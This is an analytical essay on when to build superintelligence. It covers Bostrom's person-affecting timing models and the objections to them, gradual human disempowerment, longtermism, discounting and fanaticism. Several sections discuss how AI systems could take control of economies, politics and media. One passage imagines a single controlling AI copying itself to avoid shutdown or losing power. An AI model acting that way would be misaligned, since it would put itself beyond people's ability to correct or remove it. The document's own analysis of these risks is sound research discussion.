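Bostrom excludes the interests of future generations, and notes that his 2003 work shows that very long delays can be best when those interests count. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation, whether aliens exist and whether digital minds matter morally.

Extinction is the only bad result of a launch in his models. He points out that some people might survive a launch of misaligned superintelligence, so the acceptable probability of misalignment could be higher than the acceptable probability of extinction. A commenter on the forum version objected that some outcomes are worse than death, such as a few powerful people controlling the AI and keeping everyone else in permanent servitude. Adding such outcomes to the models would lower the acceptable risk.

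### Do people care only about their own years of life?

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, argued in the same discussion that counting life-years omits much of what living people want, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and the two may roughly cancel out. He said that a wish for humanity to continue belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had left for possible future work.

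The first reply is reasonable, but the second leaves out a preference that could greatly change the answer. Another commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. People who care even modestly about humanity's future might accept that trade.

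Commenters disagreed about how much people care about future generations. One pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which most people didn't consider extinction uniquely bad. A critic with the username habryka cited plans for storing nuclear waste for centuries, and compared the paper's approach to planning for someone who would kill others to avoid dying. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on the distant future. He added that he sees the person-affecting view as one part of a more complex ethical view, not as correct all things considered, and that he thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies.

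### Would the same reasoning sacrifice 97% of humanity?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter took this literally and described a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. It would raise average life expectancy exactly as much as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, yet almost everybody would find it monstrous. The commenter added that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse, because the survivors of the first launch could have descendants.

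Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing some people to benefit others may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, and that such killing would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but also not to judge a launch by average life expectancy alone. His other models still accept large risks. The commenter noted that if a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, the basic timing rule favours launching once the risk reaches 32%.

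### Who gets the extra years?

The models assume that a successful launch gives everyone a long life. If only about 3,000 billionaires received the treatment, as one commenter suggested, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, which would justify almost no risk. Bostrom treats most questions about who benefits as outside the paper's scope. Another commenter objected to the figure of 1,400 years, and Bostrom said he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise even if the risk is high.

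Other commenters asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live much longer. They suggested ageing research and cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. One complained that the paper shows how much a medical breakthrough would lengthen the best delay but never estimates how likely one is. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify waiting longer. He thinks current cryonics has a fair chance of preserving people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up for it, and progress against ageing has been slow. He also warned that civilisation could collapse during a long wait.

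### Analysis or advice?

Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper to support faster AI development, even though it says it doesn't advocate any particular policy. Bostrom called that plausible but said that trying harder to control the message would damage whatever value his work has. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he calls "abhorrent".

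The paper's title and conclusion limit the analysis to a person-affecting view, but the sentence that calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" does not, which makes that reading easier. A failed operation kills one patient, who has usually agreed to it, while a failed launch of superintelligence would also kill people who never agreed and prevent all later generations from existing. In reply to a related complaint, Bostrom said that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it.

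### Should people alive today count for more?

Some readers wanted the person-affecting argument to go further. One argued that if possible future people count fully, there could be so many of them (perhaps more than 10^23) that everyone now alive would barely matter. This reader also said that a government that blocks a cure by pausing AI harms patients as surely as a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. Another reader answered that the patients lose a possible benefit, but the disease harms them. They die earlier under either description, so their deaths belong in the calculation. The first reader admitted that the case for speed also depends largely on the risk being low.

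*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* defends faster AI development by arguing that only short-term consequences are reasonably predictable, so governments should be reluctant to impose large, concrete harms on living people for the sake of speculative benefits in the far future. This is a fair objection to arguments that depend on events billions of years away. It is a much weaker objection to delay in general, because extinction within the next few decades would kill the same living people, and the cures they would lose through delay are also only a prediction.

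## How bad is disempowerment compared with extinction?

Bostrom's timing models and Jones's models do not treat losing control to AI as a harm in itself. If AI systems took over every important decision but cared for people so well that they lived for 1,400 years, the launch would be a complete success in Bostrom's models, and in Jones's too if people stayed rich. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort losses of control over AI by severity and put human extinction in the top class, but they also leave out disempowerment, which they consider too uncertain. This omission can change a decision, because surviving without control could be almost as good as flourishing or much worse than death.

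### How people could lose control and survive

Most accounts of disempowerment involve AI systems seizing power, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a route that requires neither a seizure nor a sudden breakthrough. In their account, societies serve people's interests as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. Companies, governments and cultures also depend on human work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI does the work, that dependence ends, and voting and buying also lose much of their influence.

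Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on what companies make. If AI systems do almost every job better and more cheaply, wages mostly disappear and people account for a shrinking share of spending. Companies then earn more by supplying one another than by supplying people, and the AI systems that decide what to build follow that demand, even if nobody wishes people harm.

Governments have similar reasons to look after their citizens. They depend largely on taxes from people's work, and on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order. A government that taxes AI companies and uses AI for administration and security can do without all of these people. Some oil-rich autocracies are a partial precedent, since their rulers get most of their money from oil and give citizens little say. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI systems to propose laws,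 write them and explain what they mean.

Beliefs that left people unable to work or raise children have tended to die out. Once AI systems keep the economy running and produce most writing, entertainment and companionship, harmful beliefs can spread without that check, possibly including the belief that people should hand over control to AI faster.

These changes can reinforce one another. AI-run companies could lobby for favourable laws, and AI-made media could persuade voters that the laws are fair, so people could not count on politics to correct the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think people might grow richer at first, even as their share of wealth and power shrinks, but could fall into poverty later.

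### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) classifies catastrophes by how they happen. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system told to make paperclips eliminates the people who might switch it off. The philosopher Toby Ord treats this suddenness as a defining feature of existential catastrophes. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

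Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

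One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. That explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent, and the world recovered from Covid-19.

Unlike Kasirzadeh's scenario, gradual disempowerment need not end in a collapse. In its mildest version, people would be rich but unable to govern themselves, while the survivors of Kasirzadeh's scenario would be poor but might still govern themselves. Someone might value these two futures very differently, even though both count as slow existential risks from AI.

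### Would people really lose control?

People might keep control by owning the machines. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that wages would disappear but points out that the income would then go to owners of capital, who are human. AI systems could invest the money for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could take more than half of it in tax and give that to people.

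Beren Millidge compares such owners to the landed aristocracy in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned nearly all the capital and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best, because most of the growth came from factories and railways rather than farmland, and new companies captured much of it. Losing even 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth would leave the original owners with about half of it after 69 rounds.

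But the newcomers who overtook the aristocrats had a legal right to own factories, and AI systems can own nothing unless governments let them. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to grant them that right, since an owner could let AI run a business unsupervised and still collect the profits. Millidge's argument about control is stronger. Managers usually have more practical power over a company than its shareholders do, and the gap would widen if the managers were AI systems that worked faster and knew far more. People could then legally own the whole economy without being able to direct it.

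Secure ownership would also leave most people with little power. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that after full automation, only a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be likely to prevent extreme inequality. Davidson thinks it much more likely that a few people will end up with nearly all the power than that aligned AI (AI that does what its users or developers want) will somehow disempower everyone. The two outcomes might not differ much for people outside that small group.

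Votes could become a formality as well. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how much they collect or how the government spends it. The example also supports the sceptics' view, because people noticed when British kings lost their power. Parliament fought a civil war against one king, who was then beheaded, and another fled the country after his opponents invited in a replacement.

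Suppose everyone had a personal AI that faithfully represented them. Davidson thinks leaders with truthful AI advisers would see a loss of control coming and cooperate to prevent it. He adds that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit replies in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and governments would have stronger AI representatives. Someone who sues a large company today can sometimes outwit it, because the company also relies on human brains. A cheap personal assistant would probably lose to the best system the company could afford.

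Kulveit proposes a state designed to protect its citizens' power, with personal AI as a useful addition. The prediction about unequal representatives is largely untested. Kulveit's research group began experiments on how AI systems bargain with one another but had to cut them back almost to nothing for lack of money.

A slow loss also gives people time to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that moves towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have gone on strike partly over AI. The paper also predicts that countries will diverge. The European Union's employment protections or the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy might slow the process or change its course, which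 makes a worldwide, permanent loss of control less likely.

But the machine-breakers did not stop mechanization, and a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people lose this leverage as they lose control, and a government with AI police doesn't have to worry that officers will refuse to confront a crowd. Resistance is most likely to succeed early on, when many people are still getting richer and may see little reason to resist.

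### What would life under AI control be worth?

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination means AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer find food and shelter, form friendships or otherwise build good lives. Disenfranchisement means humanity has no influence over how civilisation develops. A rich and peaceful life under AI control would involve disenfranchisement and perhaps domination, but not incapacitation.

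Someone who cares mainly about how well people live could consider a comfortable but disempowered future close to flourishing. Hardly anyone has a noticeable influence on civilisation today, so few would feel its loss from day to day. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of such a future as a much richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway, where everyone has a high standard of living but the only realistic ambitions are local and social.

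Some people would value control by AI systems for the systems' own sake. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a commenter argued that peaceful disempowerment is much less troubling if AI systems deserve to control the future in the way our children do. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a milder future in which humans and AI systems share power and both benefit. However, humans who share power are not disempowered, and the comparison with children assumes that AI systems have interests that matter morally, which nobody has established.

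Even a comfortable life would depend on the goodwill of systems that nobody could replace. Bales notes that disenfranchisement removes a safeguard against extinction, because the people who now make many of the decisions care whether humanity survives. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that humans probably wouldn't survive for long. In the running example, if lasting disempowerment would be worth 90 but there is a 50% chance that it soon ends in extinction, its expected value is about 45, which is less than the 50 for a world without advanced AI.

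Other people think self-government matters so much that losing it would be almost as bad as extinction. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that we should not want to be the pets of superintelligent machines, however kind they are. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens, so a slave with a gentle master is still unfree. One objection is that by this standard, an all-powerful and perfectly good God would also make everyone unfree, which many believers would not regard as a misfortune.

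*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that no reward can adequately compensate for a loss of autonomy. If that is right, disempowerment is worth less than 50 however comfortable it is, because people would be better off keeping their autonomy in a world without advanced AI. Its value could still be well above 0. A value near 0 would mean that a comfortable life without self-government is barely better than no life at all, and most people who have lived under rulers they couldn't remove have still wanted to live.

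A value near 0 is easier to defend if we are judging humanity's whole future rather than the lives of people alive today. If AI systems used almost all available resources for worthless purposes, even a well-treated human population might be a tiny part of what the future could have contained.

A value below 0 means extinction would be preferable. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the extreme version of their scenario to "cattle in an industrial farm". They mean that people would have no say in decisions, but farm animals can also suffer badly. Human rulers might be a greater danger than an AI system with no use for people, because a tyrant may want subjects, while the AI would have little reason to keep people alive and miserable. Past tyrannies have ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or a foreign power invaded. A ruler with AI soldiers, a greatly extended life and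 no foreign rivals would have much less to fear from these.

Oppression alone might not make disempowerment worse than extinction, since most people under brutal regimes prefer life to death. For that, people would have to suffer so severely and for so long that their lives were not worth living. Such outcomes may be much less likely than extinction, but there is no obvious limit to how bad they could be.

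### Adding disempowerment to the running example

Let p now be the probability that building advanced AI immediately ends in failure, and suppose that half of all failures are extinction and half are disempowerment. If extinction is worth 0 and disempowerment 60, the average failure is worth 30. Proceeding is worth 100 in the easy state and 30 in the hard one, so its expected value is 100 − 70p. Delay is worth 80 in the easy state and 55 in the hard one, because safety work still finds a fix half the time in the hard state (half of 80 plus half of 30). Its expected value is 80 − 25p.

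| Value of disempowerment | Value of an average failure | Proceed is best | Delay is best | Halt is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 45 | p below 53% | p above 53% | Never |
| 60 | 30 | p below 44% | p above 44% | Never |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 0 | p below 33% | p from 33% to 75% | p above 75% |
| −50 | −25 | p below 28% | p from 28% to 57% | p above 57% |

If disempowerment is worth 60, delay is better than halting in both states, because delay is worth 80 or 55 and halting is worth 50. This holds whenever disempowerment is worth more than 40. In this example, someone who considers disempowerment only slightly worse than a world without advanced AI therefore has no reason to halt, however likely failure is.

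Very bad outcomes can matter even if they are a small share of failures. Suppose that nine in ten failures end in extinction and the tenth in lasting suffering worth −1,000. The average failure is then worth −100, so proceeding is best only if p is below 18%, and halting is best if p is above 33%.

When a survey asks for a single probability of extinction or disempowerment, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers did, the answers don't show which outcome respondents mean or how bad they think it is. An answer of 50% could therefore support any of the three options. If the respondent means only extinction, delay is best, with an expected value of 60. If they mean only disempowerment and value it at 60, proceeding is best, at 80. If they mean only disempowerment but value it at −50, halting is best, at 50, just ahead of delay at 47.5.

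### A loss of control without a launch date

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control as having no "single defining event", whereas Bostrom's timing models put all the danger at the moment of launch. In a gradual loss of control, the danger grows as people hand over jobs and decisions to AI, perhaps for years before anyone has a superintelligent system to launch. Pausing the development of more capable AI would not necessarily help, because companies could keep replacing workers with existing systems.

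Jones's first model fits a slow loss of control better, since it assigns a risk to every year of AI use. But if AI systems were running the power grid, the food supply and the government after 20 years, a society that planned to switch them off after 40 might no longer be able to. Testing a new AI system before its release can't establish whether people could still take back control, because that also depends on what they have already handed over to older systems.

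## How much should people not yet born count?

Bostrom's timing models include only people alive today, so every year of delay means deaths that superintelligence might have prevented. Someone who also counts future generations will usually accept much longer delays. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the difference by comparing a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, an example Thorstad retells in *High risk, low reward*. On a person-affecting view, the second war is only slightly worse, because it kills about 82 million more people. Parfit thought it was many times worse, because it also prevents every later generation from existing.

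### Astronomical waste

Counting future people might seem to make speed more urgent. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars, each of which might support 10 billion people. By this estimate, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settling it is delayed.

But extinction would prevent all of those future lives. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that future, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk would reduce its expected length by the same amount. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Realistic delays would last years or decades, so reducing existential risk matters far more than avoiding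 delay.

Person-affecting and impersonal views can favor opposite choices. In the earlier example, a one-year delay cuts a 1% risk of extinction by a tenth. In expectation, the delay saves 8 million living people but loses 61 million, so someone who counts only living people should launch now. On an impersonal view, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would justify waiting a million years.

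The running example changes similarly. On an impersonal view, losing ten years of benefits hardly matters, and the main drawback of waiting is the background risk from war and pandemics, as in Binder's model. If that risk is again 0.1% a year, a success delayed by ten years is worth 99. The first row below uses the 1,400-year lives and actual death rate from the earlier comparison.

| View | Value of halting | Value of delayed success | Proceed is best | Delay is best | Halt is best |
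| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person-affecting | 3 | 93 | p below 13% | p above 13% | Never |
| Impersonal, flourishing depends heavily on AI | 50 | 99 | p below 2% | p from 2% to 99% | p above 99% |
| Impersonal, humanity could flourish without AI | 90 | 99 | p below 2% | p from 2% to 18% | p above 18% |

If p is 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, proceeding is better on the person-affecting view and delay is better on the impersonal view. If p is 25%, the median at the 2026 summit, delay is better on the person-affecting view too, and someone who thinks humanity could flourish without AI should halt.

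### Can effects on future people be ignored?

The person-affecting view rests on the plausible thought that people who never exist do not miss anything. Few of us feel that ten trillion people suffered a loss in the past second by never being born. But the view is awkward to apply to large policies, because they change who comes into existence. If a government delays AI by ten years, people will take different jobs, meet different partners and conceive children at different times. After a few generations, almost everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed without the delay.

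Suppose one policy leaves 10 billion healthy people in 2200, and another leaves 10 billion different people who are sick and miserable. A strict person-affecting view gives no reason to prefer the first. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) point out that similar reasoning would undermine much of the case for fighting climate change, because most of the expected damage falls on people not yet born.

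A "wide" person-affecting view avoids this by matching each person in one future with someone in the other and comparing how well their lives go. By this comparison, the future with the healthy population is better, even though different people live in it. The view still doesn't count the absence of extra happy people as a loss, so it can imply that leaving our descendants under a cruel AI is wrong without giving much extra weight to extinction. It seems more defensible than the strict view, though it is harder to apply when the two populations differ in size.

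### Strong longtermism and its demands

Greaves and MacAskill defend "strong longtermism", the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. Their standard for comparison is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or about 0.025 lives per $100.

For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes, which lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. Even if only 10^14 people are still to come (10 billion a century for a million years), $100 spent this way does as much good as saving 100 lives, or 4,000 times as much as spending it on bednets. On their main estimate of 10^24 future people, the same $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives.

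"The Case for Strong Longtermism" acknowledges that no hard evidence supports its figures for AI. The result also varies between risks. Searching for the remaining large asteroids saves 300,000 lives per $100 on the paper's main estimate of the future population, but only 0.00003 on its smallest, far fewer than bednets save. Part of the case therefore depends on small chances of enormous future populations, and some people think we should ignore such small chances.

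Another worry is that nobody can predict the far future well enough to improve it. Greaves and MacAskill themselves imagine a medieval longtermist who tries to help future generations by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently. They answer that some outcomes last once they have happened. We can't predict what people will want in 10,000 years, but if humanity goes extinct this century, nobody will be alive then.

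The most common objection is that longtermism would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. If humanity had a billion-year future, longtermism would favour even a 100-year delay in building AI if the delay lowered the total risk of extinction by more than 1 in 10 million. At current rates, about 6 billion people would die during that delay. According to Shulman and Thornley, a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might also cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk. It might even pay for underground colonies whose residents stay permanently cut off, ready to rebuild civilisation.

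They think voters would reject such a policy, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would remove nearly as much of the risk. Longtermists could then persuade people to pay for a few extras, such as refuges. This is a good political strategy, but whether voters would accept a policy doesn't settle how much future people matter.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there are limits to the sacrifices morality can demand, rich societies are nowhere near them. They also think people can almost always pursue the long-term good without committing atrocities. They aren't sure that far-future effects would still outweigh near-term ones if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects, because the cheapest ways to reduce risk would already have been used. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a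 minimal form of longtermism, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is right. The case for spending the next billion dollars on safety is therefore much stronger than the case for reorganising society around the far future.

### Should later lives count for less?

Time discounting can remove most of these demands. Shulman and Thornley report that American agencies use rates between 2% and 7% a year. The table shows how much a future life counts relative to a life today if those rates apply to lives as well as money.

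| Yearly rate | 100 years away | 500 years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1/7 | 1/20,000 |
| 3% | 1/19 | 1/2.6 million |
| 7% | 1/868 | 1/490 trillion |

Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate of this kind would defeat their argument.

It makes sense to discount future money because people can invest the money they have now, and because an extra dollar will probably matter less to richer descendants. Neither reason implies that a later death is less bad. If $1,000 could save more people by being invested for 50 years than by being spent today, that may be a reason to wait, but it doesn't make the people in the future matter less.

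Discounting lives themselves requires pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. One argument for it is that people are impatient and governments should respect their citizens' preferences. But citizens' impatience about their own lives doesn't obviously entitle them to discount other people's. At a rate of 3% a year, someone in 1526 could have considered one death that year worse than 2.6 million deaths today. Most moral philosophers reject pure time preference for this reason, while economists are divided. In a survey of economists who specialise in discounting, which Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% favoured a rate of zero.

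A better defence of giving future people less weight is that we owe more to our contemporaries, as we do to our families. That might justify counting each future person a tenth as much as someone alive today. This would weaken the demands of longtermism but not remove them, because the discount doesn't keep growing with time, and 10^14 future people would still count as much as 10^13 present ones.

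Discounting because civilisation may end is much easier to justify, since nobody can benefit after extinction. If the risk is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 61% chance of lasting 500 years, so a benefit that far away should count for about 61% of its full value. Even at a risk of 20% a century, it would count for about 33%, compared with 1 part in 2.6 million under a 3% annual time preference. Safety work can lower this kind of discount by reducing the risk.

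### Why a high risk can make prevention less valuable

The billion-year future in *Astronomical Waste* depends on humanity being fairly safe once it gets through the present danger. Thorstad calculates the expected value of the future if the danger continues. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century has the same extinction risk r. If humanity survives this century, it gets v now, v × (1 − r) in expectation from the next century, v × (1 − r)² from the one after, and so on, for a total of v/r.

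Now suppose safety work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, so the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. When the risk is higher, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity's expected future is also shorter, and these two effects cancel out. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, which is half a century of human life. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century, although the future has no fixed end.

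If the risk is 20% a century, surviving this century is worth five centuries of civilisation, including this one. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is then worth five years of civilisation instead of Bostrom's 10 million years of delay. If $1 billion still lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, and each century contains 10 billion people, $100 saves 0.05 lives, only twice as many as the same amount spent on bednets.

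Optimistic assumptions raise the value of cutting risk by less than one might expect. If each century is better than the last by a constant amount, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century when the risk per century, r, is 20%. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction, the same cut is worth about 60 centuries, which is a lot but far from millions. If every century is equally valuable, cutting the risk by 10% in this and every future century is worth five-ninths of a century.

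### A time of perils

Prevention becomes far more valuable if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they learn how to destroy themselves and before they learn to control that power. Thorstad calculates the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by 10%, assuming the risk is 20% a century during the perilous period and much lower afterwards.

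| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 20 perilous centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Reducing extinction risk now protects many future generations only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but little danger afterward, should do a great deal to survive it. If the same danger will last all year, surviving Saturday achieves little, and it makes more sense to enjoy the time that is left.

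Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting safety. Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, but neither he nor later writers explain how wisdom would reduce risk so much. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but people who expect a high risk worry mainly about engineered diseases and AI, which could follow the settlers. Future technology may also be more dangerous than ours.

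This is a serious challenge to anyone who thinks both that the risk is very high and that the future is astronomically valuable. It is weaker against someone who is unsure whether the perils will end. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever. The 10% cut in risk is then worth about 16 centuries, more than 100 times what it is worth if the risk never falls.

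### Would aligned AI make humanity safe?

Advanced AI is the most obvious candidate for ending the time of perils. An aligned superintelligence could detect new diseases early, enforce arms agreements and stop anyone from building a hostile rival. Thorstad mentions the idea that AI might put civilisation under one controller that could manage every risk, but sets it aside as too large for the paper.

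The risk would have to fall from 20% a century to 0.1%, a factor of 200. Aligning one system would not guarantee this, because people or AI systems would presumably keep building more powerful successors. A single controller could forbid that, and could copy itself to avoid dying or losing power. But people might not be able to remove such a controller if it turned out to be wrong, so the most secure form of safety could also permanently disempower them.

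If aligned AI would end the perils, waiting for it prolongs the background risk. That risk was only 0.1% a year in the running example. If it were 1% a year and halting were still worth 50, a success delayed by ten years would be worth about 90. Proceeding would then be best for p below about 17%, instead of 2%. Someone who cares about future generations can therefore favour speed if other dangers are high and AI is likely to remove them.

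### Could faster growth reduce the total risk?

*Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), makes a more general case for speed. It begins with "state risk", the danger of living with a given level of technology. If humanity needs 100 years to get past a level that carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 10%. If technology advances twice as fast, humanity gets past that level in 50 years and the total risk falls to about 5%. If technology stops advancing, humanity stays at that level until a catastrophe happens.

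Wealth adds a second effect, because people will pay more for safety as they grow richer. The yearly risk can then rise at first and fall later, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the curvature of utility is above 1. In one simulation, the risk is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall after about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival there is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

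The argument is weaker for what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "transition risk", which comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it. If launching superintelligence is a single gamble with fixed odds, as in Jones's second model, launching sooner doesn't change the odds. If doubling the speed of development more than doubles the danger each year, going faster raises the total risk. This second case seems a reasonable description of a race to build AI, since safety research takes time and companies in a hurry may skip tests.

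The result for state risk also assumes that all technology speeds up together. If AI speeds up but safety measures don't, the total risk can rise, and in one of their examples the chance of survival falls to zero. Growiec and Prettner likewise find that faster growth increases the danger if advanced AI does nothing to reduce existential risks. The Kuznets curve also depends on good policy, but each country has reason to let others pay for global safety.

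Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of the paper, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and could be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress. It applies much less to a pause in the most dangerous AI research, during which vaccines, safety research and the rest of the economy could continue to advance.

### A future worth having

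The future's value depends on more than survival. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who uses superintelligence to conquer the world and leaves power to an AI successor with the same aims. Such a regime could last as long as civilisation does and rule an enormous population.

Preventing that outcome matters even to many people who don't regard extinction as an exceptional loss, because a large population will exist either way and the outcome affects how well it lives. It also matters to people who see little point in prolonging the future because they expect it to be bad on balance.

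Improving the quality of the future can be worth more than making survival more likely. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and a surviving future would on average achieve 20% of the best it could. Making survival certain would raise the expected value from 18% to 20% of the best possible. Raising the average quality of a surviving future from 20% to 30% instead would raise the expected value to 27%.

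A delay can therefore make extinction less likely and still lower the expected value of the future. Suppose a good future is worth 100, a permanent dictatorship 10, and extinction 0. A pause lowers the probability of extinction by two percentage points, but it also lets a less scrupulous government catch up, which shifts three percentage points of probability from good futures to dictatorship. Even if every future saved from extinction is a good one, the pause adds 2 to the expected value by reducing extinction risk and subtracts 2.7 by making dictatorship more likely.

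## Should very small probabilities be ignored?

On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the size of the future, giving $100 to AI safety does as much good in expectation as saving a trillion lives. But the $100 has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe, so it would almost certainly save nobody. Many people suspect that the reasoning is mistaken when such a small chance outweighs a guaranteed benefit, and some philosophers conclude that we should ignore very small probabilities.

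### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep this promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, compared with the one he would lose, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

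A more sceptical Pascal would still hand over his wallet, because the mugger could promise more. Pascal could answer that bigger promises are less believable, but this helps only if his confidence falls at least as fast as the promises grow. The mugger's story also doesn't have to involve magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub claims that buying a pint will help a brewery pay the electricity bill for its vaccine research, and so might save humanity from a deadly disease.

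Philosophers call the underlying problem fanaticism. A fanatical theory implies that for any guaranteed benefit, however large, and any probability, however small, there is some finite prize big enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the guaranteed benefit. Maximising expected value has this implication if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be.

Fanaticism can support either side of the AI debate, depending on which side describes the more extreme outcome. In the running example, suppose that building AI now has an additional one-in-a-million chance of creating a future worth a billion, on the scale where flourishing is worth 100. That adds 1,000 to the expected value of proceeding, which makes it the best option even if extinction is 99% likely. If that unlikely future is instead one of suffering, worth minus a billion, proceeding is the worst option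 even with no chance of extinction.

### A chain of good trades

Avoiding fanaticism is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by 0.1%.

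| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 700 | 10^700 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade looks excellent, but someone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

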